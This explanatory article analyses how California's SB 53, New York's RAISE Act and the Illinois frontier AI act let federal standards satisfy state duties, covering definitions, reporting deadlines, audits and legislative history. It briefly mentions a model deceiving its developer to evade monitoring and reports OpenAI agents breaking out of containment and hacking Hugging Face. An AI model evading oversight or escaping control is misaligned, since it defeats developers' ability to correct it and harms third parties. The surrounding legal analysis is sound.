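# How California, New York and Illinois let federal standards satisfy their frontier AI laws

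## The three state laws and the clause they share

Three US states regulate the developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, often called frontier models. California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), and Illinois has the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (the Illinois act). All three laws require developers to publish how they handle the risk of very large-scale harm and to report serious incidents to the state.

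Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, when the law firm Morrison Foerster published *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, but each of the three state laws contains an interoperability clause that allows for future federal rules. If a state agency recognises a federal standard as good enough, a developer can meet certain state duties by complying with that standard.

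California's SB 53 came first and inspired the other two laws, as Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues note in *Trust but Verify* (2026). Long passages are identical, and the differences are often only a few words. New York's current text is in S8828, which repealed the first version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 and replaced it with a new article. Some online copies of the state's code still show the 2025 version.

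### Whom and what the laws cover

The definitions come from California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat them almost word for word.

The three laws define a "foundation model" as an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the training into stages.

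A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties fall only on large frontier developers.

Most of those duties concern catastrophic risk. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

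- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The laws exclude risks from information already available elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

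A critical safety incident, the event that a developer must report, is any of four things:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour), or their modification or theft, where death or bodily injury results;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
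4. a frontier model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

This list is narrow, since only deception of the developer can trigger a report before anyone is harmed. Under the law's plain wording, stealing the weights of a leading model is not a critical safety incident if the thief has not yet used them. After OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the state said the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

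### What developers must do

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the developer uses, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. California and Illinois require the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" these topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

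Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report need only give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, say how much outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. Either kind of developer can include the report in a longer document, such as the "system card" that companies commonly publish with a model. Only Illinois requires large developers' summaries to be machine-readable.

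Some risks arise before release, while the company's own staff are using the model. Large developers must therefore send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. In California, a developer can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the agency in writing, but New York requires the agency's agreement, and the Illinois text also provides for such agreement. Both the summaries and incident reports are confidential.

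Incident reporting applies to all frontier developers, and here the laws differ most visibly.

| Law | Agency that receives reports | In effect | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 | 15 days from discovering the incident |
| RAISE Act (New York) | An office within the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has |
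| Illinois act | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, together with the Attorney General | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |

The reporting periods also start at different points. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours may begin when a developer has good reason to suspect an incident, even if it is still investigating. In California, the 15 days run from discovery of the incident, which arguably comes later. In all three states, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

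Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring audits. Every year, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance with the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The act sets no later start date for transparency reports, so that duty appears to begin in January 2027, although some of what a large developer must report concerns a framework that the act does not require until a year later.

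New York and Illinois also bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts, and has paid its share of the cost of administering the law. KPMG's August 2026 comparison, *State AI Safety Laws*, lists the statement and the fee as Illinois requirements only, but New York's S8828 contains both. All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and each state's attorney general can sue for civil penalties. The California and Illinois laws protect employees who report dangers, but S8828 does not.

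### How many models the threshold still catches

Nearly all of this depends on the threshold of 10^26 operations, which has quickly become dated. In October 2025, weeks after California's governor signed SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside estimates that only a few models exceeded it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected that other major laboratories would probably cross the threshold soon, but said they might not need to, because better algorithms could let developers train more capable, and riskier, models with less computing.

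This is largely what happened at at least one leading company, Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. This matters because the state laws count those later stages as well as pretraining, the first and usually largest stage.

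Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same discussion, pointed out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26. If even one of them did, Anthropic is a frontier developer, since the definition requires only that a company has trained or begun to train one such model. The framework, the transparency report and the incident report would still apply only to frontier models, so a Claude model below the threshold falls outside them however capable it is and however large its developer. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with such models but do not require it. The RAISE Act does not mention them.

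The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a rule based on 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss some powerful models. He blamed reliance on that threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25, and it expects the change to cover more of its own models. The threshold probably doesn't fully explain why the incident fell outside regulation, though. Even if the model had been well above 10^26, a hack that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage would have qualified only if the model had deceived its developer in the way the fourth definition describes.

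Laboratories usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons, as McCandlish acknowledged, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a model legally counts as a frontier model. Outside analysts had to guess Claude's figures until the December disclosure, and most guessed too high.

The California Legislature expected the definitions to become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider how easily outsiders could verify who is covered, and align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. The computing threshold stays at 10^26 operations unless the legislature changes it. In New York and Illinois, the agencies are to include any proposed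 updates in their annual reports, which begin in 2028 and 2029.

Larger changes may come before that review. On 18 November 2026 the Governor of California released recommendations for compulsory independent testing, wider incident reporting and state-set baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature adopts them, a federal standard that matches SB 53 today might no longer match it.

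### The clause in five steps

The mechanism is much the same in all three laws:

1. The state agency designates a federal standard. This is a formal decision that a particular federal law, regulation or guidance document qualifies, chiefly because its rules on incident reporting are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. In California and New York the agency "may" do this by regulation. In Illinois it "shall" do so on its website.
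2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard sends the agency a declaration of intent. This is optional, and a developer that prefers the state's own rules can simply go on following them.
3. Federal compliance then counts as state compliance. The laws speak of the developer being "deemed in compliance", but only "to the extent that" it actually meets the federal standard. How much of the state law this covers varies, from the incident-reporting duty alone in New York to, on the face of the text, the whole act in Illinois.
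4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, that failure is a violation of state law.
5. Either side can end the arrangement. The developer can revoke its declaration at any time. The agencies in California and New York must revoke a designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions; the Illinois agency must instead issue updated guidance on its website.

Suppose a federal agency required developers to report the same four kinds of incident as SB 53 within ten days, with the same 24-hour rule for emergencies, and California's Office of Emergency Services designated that regulation. A developer that had declared its intent to comply with the regulation could report to the federal agency on day nine, and California would treat its own reporting duty as met. If the developer reported on day twelve, it would break California law, even though SB 53 gives other developers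 15 days, because its declaration made the federal deadline binding under state law.

The clause lets federal compliance replace only duties that the state laws impose. Those laws do not require incident reports for models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the clause has no effect on incident reporting for those models.

In December 2026, only California's clause is in force. The New York and Illinois clauses take effect with the rest of those laws on 1 January 2027. Even in California, a developer can't comply by meeting a federal standard until the Office of Emergency Services designates one.

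## Why the legislatures wrote the clause and what they left out

### California: a late addition

The interoperability clause entered SB 53 in the last days before the bill passed. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a staff summary of the 2 September 2025 version, lists no way to comply through federal standards. Under that version, developers would have reported incidents to the Attorney General. On 5 September the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted extensive amendments that moved incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists that office's power to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents among the new version's provisions.

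The clause's absence from a summary is weak evidence that the bill lacked it. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) also omits the clause, although it summarises the 5 September version, which certainly had one. The choice of agency is better evidence of the clause's date, because the clause gives its power to an office that received no incident reports under the earlier version. In its present form, the clause can therefore hardly be older than 5 September.

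It is harder to tell who asked for the clause. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the Assembly committee on 11 September that the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. Wiener gave much the same account. But nobody at that hearing mentioned the clause, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee left it out of a long list of concessions to the bill's opponents, which included dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In their letter, as the committee reprinted it, the business groups complained about trade secrets, penalties and the revenue threshold, but did not raise federal standards. The governor's side therefore seems the more likely source, and the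 governor had recently received a request of this kind.

### What OpenAI asked for

The request came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 11 August 2025. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) proposed that California treat frontier developers as compliant with its own requirements if they signed a parallel framework such as the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that developers of general-purpose models can use to show that they meet the EU AI Act. A safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, would also suffice.

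Lehane argued that the proposal would spare companies duplicate and inconsistent rules, and that Chinese competitors would ignore state laws and gain from the burden on American firms. He also argued that national bodies can run tests that a state can't, because some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. He is right about testing, but that supports little of the proposal because SB 53 does not ask California to test models. An agreement to let CAISI test a model would therefore replace little of what the law requires.

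OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the EU code and had committed to working with CAISI, so it stood to qualify by both routes before California had a law. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by a critic writing as nomadsvagabonds, called the proposal "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that a company would choose whichever regulator suited it best. The criticism has some force because Lehane's test was whether a company had signed, and a company can sign a code and then break it. A year later, however, OpenAI wanted California to regulate more, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

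California adopted its clause less than four weeks after the letter, which may have prompted it. The clause shares the letter's general aim but leaves out most of the method it requested. A developer gets credit for meeting a designated federal standard, but not for merely signing one. The EU code doesn't count, and neither does a private agreement between one company and one agency, because it isn't a law, a regulation or a guidance document.

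### What California's officials expected

Newsom (2025) explained the clause in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* on 29 September. He wrote that if Congress or the federal government adopted standards that "maintain or exceed" the protections in SB 53, California would need to align with them so that businesses did not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He described the clause as a compliance pathway for incident reporting. Beyond incident reporting, he encouraged the Legislature to watch for federal standards and align the law with them, while keeping SB 53's "high bar".

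So Newsom saw the clause as a partial solution. On his reading, the Legislature would have to make a further decision about any federal rule on published safety frameworks, however good the rule was. He did not say what California should do in the more awkward case, where the federal government adopts a standard weaker than SB 53.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the clause "may lay the framework for a national standard" for reporting harmful events. The committee did not explain how, but presumably federal officials who wanted to spare companies a second set of reports would have a reason to match California's requirements.

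Supporters of the bill accepted federal rules in principle. Wiener told the committee that in an ideal world one federal regulation would apply everywhere, but that Congress had never passed even a basic data privacy law and he didn't expect it to act soon. Anthropic, the one frontier developer that publicly backed the bill, wrote to the committee that it preferred federal rules but that AI would keep advancing before Washington reached agreement. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reported that Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, repeated after the signing that federal standards were essential to avoid a patchwork of state rules. OpenAI and the bill's supporters thus agreed that there should eventually be a national standard but disagreed about how much a state should demand in the meantime.

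### New York: the California template

New York's clause most likely arrived with S8828 in 2026, because that bill rebuilt the RAISE Act on California's wording. The 2025 bill, S6953-B, was different in design and applied to developers that spent over $100 million on computing, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the 2025 bill with California's law and doesn't mention any way to comply with the bill by meeting federal standards. This is only weak evidence that the bill had no such clause, because the comparison doesn't mention California's clause either.

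Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025, technology lobbyists argued that companies needed uniform state laws and negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Hochul said the result created "a unified benchmark" with California while the federal government lagged behind, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*. She signed a week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, and the remarks Axios quoted do not mention a future federal standard that New York might accept. The state may have adopted the clause mainly because it was part of the California text, though its drafters limited it to incident reporting.

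### Illinois: eight days in May

Illinois first copied California's clause and then rewrote it. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the copied version on 11 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, 2026) and the rewritten version eight days later (*Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, 2026).

| Feature | Amendment 1 (11 May 2026) | Amendment 2 (19 May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the bill | Part of section 15, on incident reporting | A new section 17, "Interoperability" |
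| Agency's role | May designate a federal standard by rule | Must designate one or more on its website |
| Federal incident reporting | Substantially equivalent or stricter | The same |
| Federal approach to catastrophic risk | Intended to assess, detect or mitigate it | Must also do so in ways substantially equivalent to the act |
| Federal audits | No condition | Independent audits, substantially equivalent or stricter |
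| State duties that federal compliance can meet | Those in section 15 | Those in the whole act |
| If the standard stops qualifying | Agency must repeal its rule | Agency must issue updated guidance |

The wider conditions appeared on 19 May. The enacted law keeps the second amendment's mandatory designation, reference to the whole act and rule on updated guidance.

Section 10 of both versions of the bill required large developers to hire independent auditors. The first amendment offered relief only from section 15, so a federal standard could not have exempted developers from the audits. The second amendment extended relief to the whole act, so a federal standard that covered only incident reporting might have let developers avoid the audits as well. The new audit condition prevents that. The drafters also required the agency to designate at least one federal document but didn't say what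 it should do if none qualifies.

In the days between the two amendments, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the state Senate in written testimony that the company wanted a path toward "harmonization with emerging national standards", according to Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026), a round-up on the news site Capitol Fax. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315 by then. The timing is consistent with a request from industry for a broader clause but doesn't show that there was one, and the stricter conditions look more like the work of people who wanted to protect the audits. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later said that the country should ultimately have national standards, and that in their absence the three state laws were helping to create a "de facto nationwide approach", Capitol News Illinois reported. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, according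 to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

### SB 3444 and the European route

Niedermeyer made the remark about harmonization to defend OpenAI's support for a different Illinois bill, SB 3444. Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill in February 2026, and Cutinello, a reporter for *The Daily Line*, described it as an OpenAI initiative.

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms". It defined these as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled through certain weapons or through conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. The bill would have protected a developer that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol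 and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release.

The bill offered another way to meet these conditions. A developer that had produced a broadly similar safety protocol would count as compliant if it did either of the following:

- agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the article that provides for codes of practice;
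- made an agreement with a federal agency that gave the agency access to its frontier models for research and evaluation, facilitated the assessment of dangers such as cyber and biological risks, and allowed the government to release information about evaluations of models already on the market.

A developer that relied on a federal agreement also had to certify to the Attorney General that the agreement met these terms.

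These are the two routes from Lehane's letter, with more detail about what a federal agreement must contain. But SB 3444 offered companies much more than Lehane had requested. He had asked California to excuse them from duplicate rules, while the bill would have let a commitment made in Europe help protect a company from lawsuits in Illinois over mass deaths. The bill also set no penalty for a developer that agreed to the EU requirements and then broke them, whereas the enacted clauses make a comparable failure a violation of state law. The federal route in SB 3444 did not require incident reporting, so an agreement that satisfied it would fail the first test in all three enacted laws.

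The liability shield attracted most of the criticism. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", as Miller noted. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had co-sponsored SB 53, said the bill had a slim chance of passing. He cited his group's poll, in which 90 percent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026), an April instalment of the same column. In May Niedermeyer disowned the shield. She said OpenAI had testified for the bill partly because it offered a path to national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the shield for approval.

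SB 3444 never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records three extensions of the committee deadline before the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, three days after Edly-Allen filed the wider clause in SB 315.

### Other ways to write the clause

SB 3444 would also have deferred to federal rules automatically. The whole act would have stopped applying as soon as the federal government enacted a law or adopted regulations with "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers. One advantage over the enacted clauses is that nobody has to wait for a state agency. In California and New York the agency "may" designate a standard, so it could decline to designate a good one, and developers would have to follow two sets of rules until it acted.

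A federal law can overlap with a state law and still be much weaker. A federal law that required only one short safety statement a year might overlap enough to end the state law, and the courts would have to decide how much overlap was enough. Under SB 3444, developers would at least have lost their liability shield when the act lapsed. The same sentence in SB 53 would only have removed duties, which would have given developers a strong reason to seek a weak federal law.

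Illinois legislators were dealing with this problem in environmental law that same month. The state's Pollution Control Board must generally adopt certain federal environmental rules through a fast procedure when those rules change. In May 2026 the Senate passed House Bill 5070, which would stop the board from using that procedure to weaken state protections after a federal rollback, according to Miller, who cited a statement by the bill's Senate sponsor, Laura Ellman. The AI laws guard against the same danger by requiring that a federal standard be substantially equivalent or stricter.

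The legislatures could also have omitted the clause, as California seems to have planned to do until September 2025. There was no federal standard to coordinate with, and a legislature can always amend its law when one appears. Newsom expected California's legislature to do that for most of SB 53 anyway. Without a clause, the state also keeps receiving its own reports. Both Illinois amendments specify that a qualifying federal standard need not require any report to the state, so Illinois could learn of an incident later than it otherwise would, or only if a federal agency told it.

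The usual argument for a clause is that it spares companies from duplicate reporting while they are trying to contain an emergency. An agency can also generally respond faster than a legislature. But a clause saves little work on incident reports. Illinois asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short plain description, and a company that has already written this for a federal agency could also send it to Illinois. Duplication adds far more work where the law requires audits and detailed frameworks, so the case for a clause is stronger in Illinois than in New York, which limited its clause to incident reporting.

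Recognising foreign rules would have had an immediate effect. The EU's code already existed in August 2025, when there was no comparable federal standard, and Lehane argued that its requirements resembled many of those California was considering. A clause limited to federal standards does not help developers until the federal government acts. The main objection to recognising the EU code is that European officials could change it without consulting any American state. The legislatures could have addressed this with the check they already had, by letting the agency designate the code if it was strict enough and withdraw the designation if the code changed, but they did not. Following the code does not by itself meet any state duty, though the work is still of some use under the state laws because a large developer's framework must describe how it incorporates international standards.

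A state agency would have to judge each agreement between a company and a federal agency separately, because each company negotiates its own terms, which may be confidential and may change. A law, regulation or guidance document is the same for everyone, so the state agency needs to assess it only once.

The last sentence of SB 3444 would have accepted compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework. This could have removed more duplication straight away than any of the other alternatives, because the three laws are so similar. The enacted clauses recognise only federal standards, so from January 2027 a developer must report the same incident to all three states. But New York and Illinois had a good reason to refuse simple mutual recognition, because a developer could then have chosen California's longer reporting deadline.

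## Working out which state duties a federal standard can replace

All three laws treat a developer that has declared its intent and meets a designated federal standard as "deemed in compliance" with part or all of the state law. California's law says "with this section", New York's "with subdivision three of this section", and Illinois's "with this Act". Which duties a federal standard can replace therefore depends on where each duty appears in the statute.

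### California and New York: incident reporting only

California's clause on federal standards is in section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code. That section places only two duties on developers: the incident report and the 24-hour disclosure of imminent danger. A federal standard can therefore replace only those two duties. The framework, the transparency report and the ban on misleading statements are in section 22757.12, and the whistleblower protections are in the Labor Code.

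The developer's duty to send summaries of risk from internal use comes from section 22757.12(d), so a developer that follows a federal standard must still send them to the state. The duty is easy to misattribute to section 22757.13, which requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a confidential channel for receiving the summaries. The summaries matter because they give the state regular information about models that a company may not have released yet, whereas an incident report arrives only after something has gone wrong.

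Unlike California, New York puts the internal-use summaries in the same section as incident reporting and the interoperability clause, section 1422 in the New York State Senate text. If the drafters had kept California's phrase "this section", a federal standard on incident reporting could have replaced the summaries too. They wrote "subdivision three" instead, and the summaries are in subdivision two, so the result is the same as in California. The choice looks deliberate. The drafters seem to have moved the summaries while adapting California's text, because the confidentiality rule in section 1422 still describes them as reports under section 1421, the counterpart of California's section 22757.12.

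The clause refers to subdivision three "of this section", meaning section 1422. Section 1421 also has a subdivision three, which contains the transparency report, but the clause does not cover that subdivision, so the report is still required.

Unlike California, New York requires a developer that follows a federal standard to send the state a copy of each federal incident report at the same time as it sends the report to federal authorities. The federal standard governs the report's deadline and contents.

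Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, also reads the California and New York clauses as covering only incident reporting. State law still requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, even if the company reports them to the federal government instead of the state.

### The duties one by one

The table below shows whether a designated federal standard can replace each of nine duties. "Unclear" in the Illinois column means that a federal standard can replace the duty if it contains an equivalent one, but the act's wording leaves it unclear whether a standard without an equivalent can do so.

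| State duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident report | Replaceable | Replaceable, with a copy to the state | Replaceable |
| 24-hour disclosure of imminent danger | Replaceable | Replaceable | Replaceable |
| Frontier AI framework | Stays | Stays | Unclear |
| Transparency report | Stays | Stays | Unclear |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Stays | Stays | Unclear |
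| Independent audit | No such duty | No such duty | Replaceable, perhaps only in part |
| Disclosure statement and fees | No such duty | Stays | Unclear |
| Whistleblower protection | Stays | No such duty | Unclear |
| Ban on misleading statements | Stays | Stays | Unclear |

A federal standard may replace only part of the Illinois audit, because the state and federal audits may examine different things. The state audit checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, the transparency report, the internal-use summaries and the ban on misleading statements. To qualify for designation, a federal standard must require audits of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and incident reporting. A federal auditor could examine both without looking at a transparency report. Depending on how the Illinois clause is read, the developer might then still need a state audit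 of its transparency reports.

### Two readings of the Illinois clause

Under Section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly text, a developer is "deemed in compliance with this Act to the extent that" it meets the designated federal standard. Law firms have summarised this provision in two ways.

On the broad reading, a developer that meets the federal standard has met every duty in the Illinois act. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* and Thompson Coburn's *Illinois’s New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describe the clause this way, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) uses similar wording.

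On the narrow reading, federal compliance counts only towards state duties that have a match in the federal standard. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July 2026 client alert from Morrison Foerster, takes this view and describes the developer as compliant with the "corresponding requirements" of the act. The word "corresponding" does not appear in section 17. Neither Morrison Foerster nor Latham & Watkins gives reasons for its wording, so the alerts are weak evidence of how a court would decide.

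Suppose Illinois designates a federal regulation that requires incident reports within 72 hours, a published plan for managing catastrophic risk and a yearly outside audit, but contains nothing about fees or whistleblowers. A company declares its intent to comply with the regulation and meets every requirement. On the broad reading, the company could stop paying its share of the state agency's costs and close the anonymous channel its staff use to report dangers. On the narrow reading, it would have to keep paying and keep the channel open.

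#### The case for the broad reading

The text supports the broad reading more than one might expect. Taken literally, "to the extent that" refers to how fully the developer meets the federal standard, not how much of the Illinois act that standard covers. On this reading, Illinois must treat a developer that meets the whole federal standard as fully compliant with the act.

The drafters also used narrower wording elsewhere in the act. Under section 10, a developer may publish its transparency report inside a longer document and is then "deemed in compliance with the applicable paragraph". Similar wording in section 17 would have made the narrow reading certain. Instead, the drafters' May 2026 rewrite widened the relief from section 15 to the whole act.

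#### The case for the narrow reading

The literal reading is hard to apply when a developer meets only part of the federal standard. Suppose a company passes its federal audit but files an incident report two days late. Illinois must then treat it as compliant "to the extent" that it met the federal standard. That can't mean full compliance and presumably doesn't mean none, since a legislature that wanted to give complete relief or none could have written "if". The sensible approach is to give credit by subject, so that the company has met the audit duty but not the reporting duty. On that approach, a federal standard with no rule on whistleblowers gives the state no basis for treating the company as compliant with the whistleblower section.

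The conditions for designation also favour the narrow reading. The Illinois agency must check that a federal standard is substantially equivalent on incident reporting, catastrophic risk and audits, but it need not look for any federal rule on fees, disclosure statements or whistleblowers. It would be odd for the legislature to protect some duties this way and give up the others without requiring a federal equivalent. A defender of the broad reading could answer that the legislature protected the duties it cared about most and treated the rest as paperwork. That is plausible for the disclosure statement, but hard to believe for the ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

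A more technical argument comes from section 18, which contains the disclosure statement and the fee. Its main rule applies "except as otherwise provided in this Section", so it allows for exceptions within section 18 but does not mention section 17. The fees also cover the agency's costs of administering the act, including designating federal standards and handling declarations of intent. On the broad reading, if every large developer chose the federal route, none would have to pay the cost of running it.

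The broad reading has its worst effect on whistleblowers. Section 20 protects certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company has violated the act, and failing to meet a designated federal standard counts as a violation. On the broad reading, a company that met the standard could punish an employee who had reasonable cause to believe it hadn't. Employees would then have less reason to report suspected violations, and the state would lose one of its main ways of discovering companies that don't meet the standard.

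#### Section 30 and the balance of the arguments

Section 17 must be an exception to section 30, which makes the act's duties "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law". Other law includes federal law, so without an exception a company would owe both its federal and state duties. It would have to report every incident twice, and section 17 would have no effect. Courts usually avoid an interpretation that makes part of a statute useless, and they usually let a specific rule prevail over a general one.

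If cumulative duties are the general rule, a court deciding how large the exception is has some reason to read it no more widely than its words require. This supports the narrow reading, but only slightly. The rest of section 30 protects duties under other laws from the Illinois act, not duties under the act from other laws. California and New York also have nearly the same sentence on cumulative duties alongside their much smaller clauses, so the Illinois drafters probably copied it with the rest of the template rather than writing it to limit section 17.

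Whichever reading is right, a company that follows a federal standard must still comply with Illinois's separate Whistleblower Act, because that act is "other law" under section 30. Employees would keep that act's protections even if they lost the ones in section 20.

The text better supports the narrow reading, mainly because that reading can account for what happens when a company meets only part of a federal standard. The broad reading relies heavily on the words "this Act", and the drafting is not careful enough to justify that reliance. Section 15, for example, refers to employee reports "made under Section 30", although the whistleblower protections are in section 20. A court could still reasonably choose the broad reading, and the legislature could remove the doubt by adding Morrison Foerster's word "corresponding".

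Even on the narrow reading, the Illinois clause covers much more than the other two. A developer could meet the Illinois framework duty through a federal standard that required an equivalent published safety framework. No federal standard, however strict, could replace the framework duty under the California or New York clause. The Illinois framework and audit duties do not begin until 2028, so if the agency designated a standard in 2027, the ambiguity would probably first affect disclosure statements, fees and whistleblower rules.

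#### The same phrase in California and New York

California and New York also use the phrase "to the extent that", but it matters less there because their clauses cover only incident reporting. It could still matter if a federal standard applied to fewer models than the state laws. For example, if a federal reporting rule covered only models trained with more than 10^27 operations, a company whose model was trained with 5 × 10^26 would satisfy the rule without ever reporting an incident with that model.

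Taken literally, the California clause would then excuse the company from reporting such an incident to anyone. If the clause instead excuses only duties that the federal rule also imposes, the company must still report to the state, because the federal rule imposes none for that model. The state agency could avoid the problem by refusing to designate the rule. Aligning the state and federal definitions would also solve it, and California has a separate procedure that could do this.

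### How federal definitions can enter California law

Under section 22757.14 of SB 53, the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year. It must align its recommendations with federal definitions where the law's purposes allow, and consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal guidance.

The interoperability clause is optional for developers, but if California adopted a federal definition through this procedure, it would apply to every company. The definition would determine who owes most of the duties in SB 53, including the framework and the transparency report. A higher federal threshold could free some companies from the law entirely, and a lower one could bring new companies into it.

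Federal guidance also has less force over definitions. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a guidance document under the interoperability clause, but the Department of Technology has to align only with definitions in laws and regulations. If a federal agency suggested a threshold in guidance, the department would have to consider it but could recommend a different one.

Only the legislature can put the department's recommendations into effect. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change the definitions by regulation. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments replaced that power with the department's annual report. Requiring a vote is slower, but it prevents a weak federal definition from narrowing SB 53 automatically.

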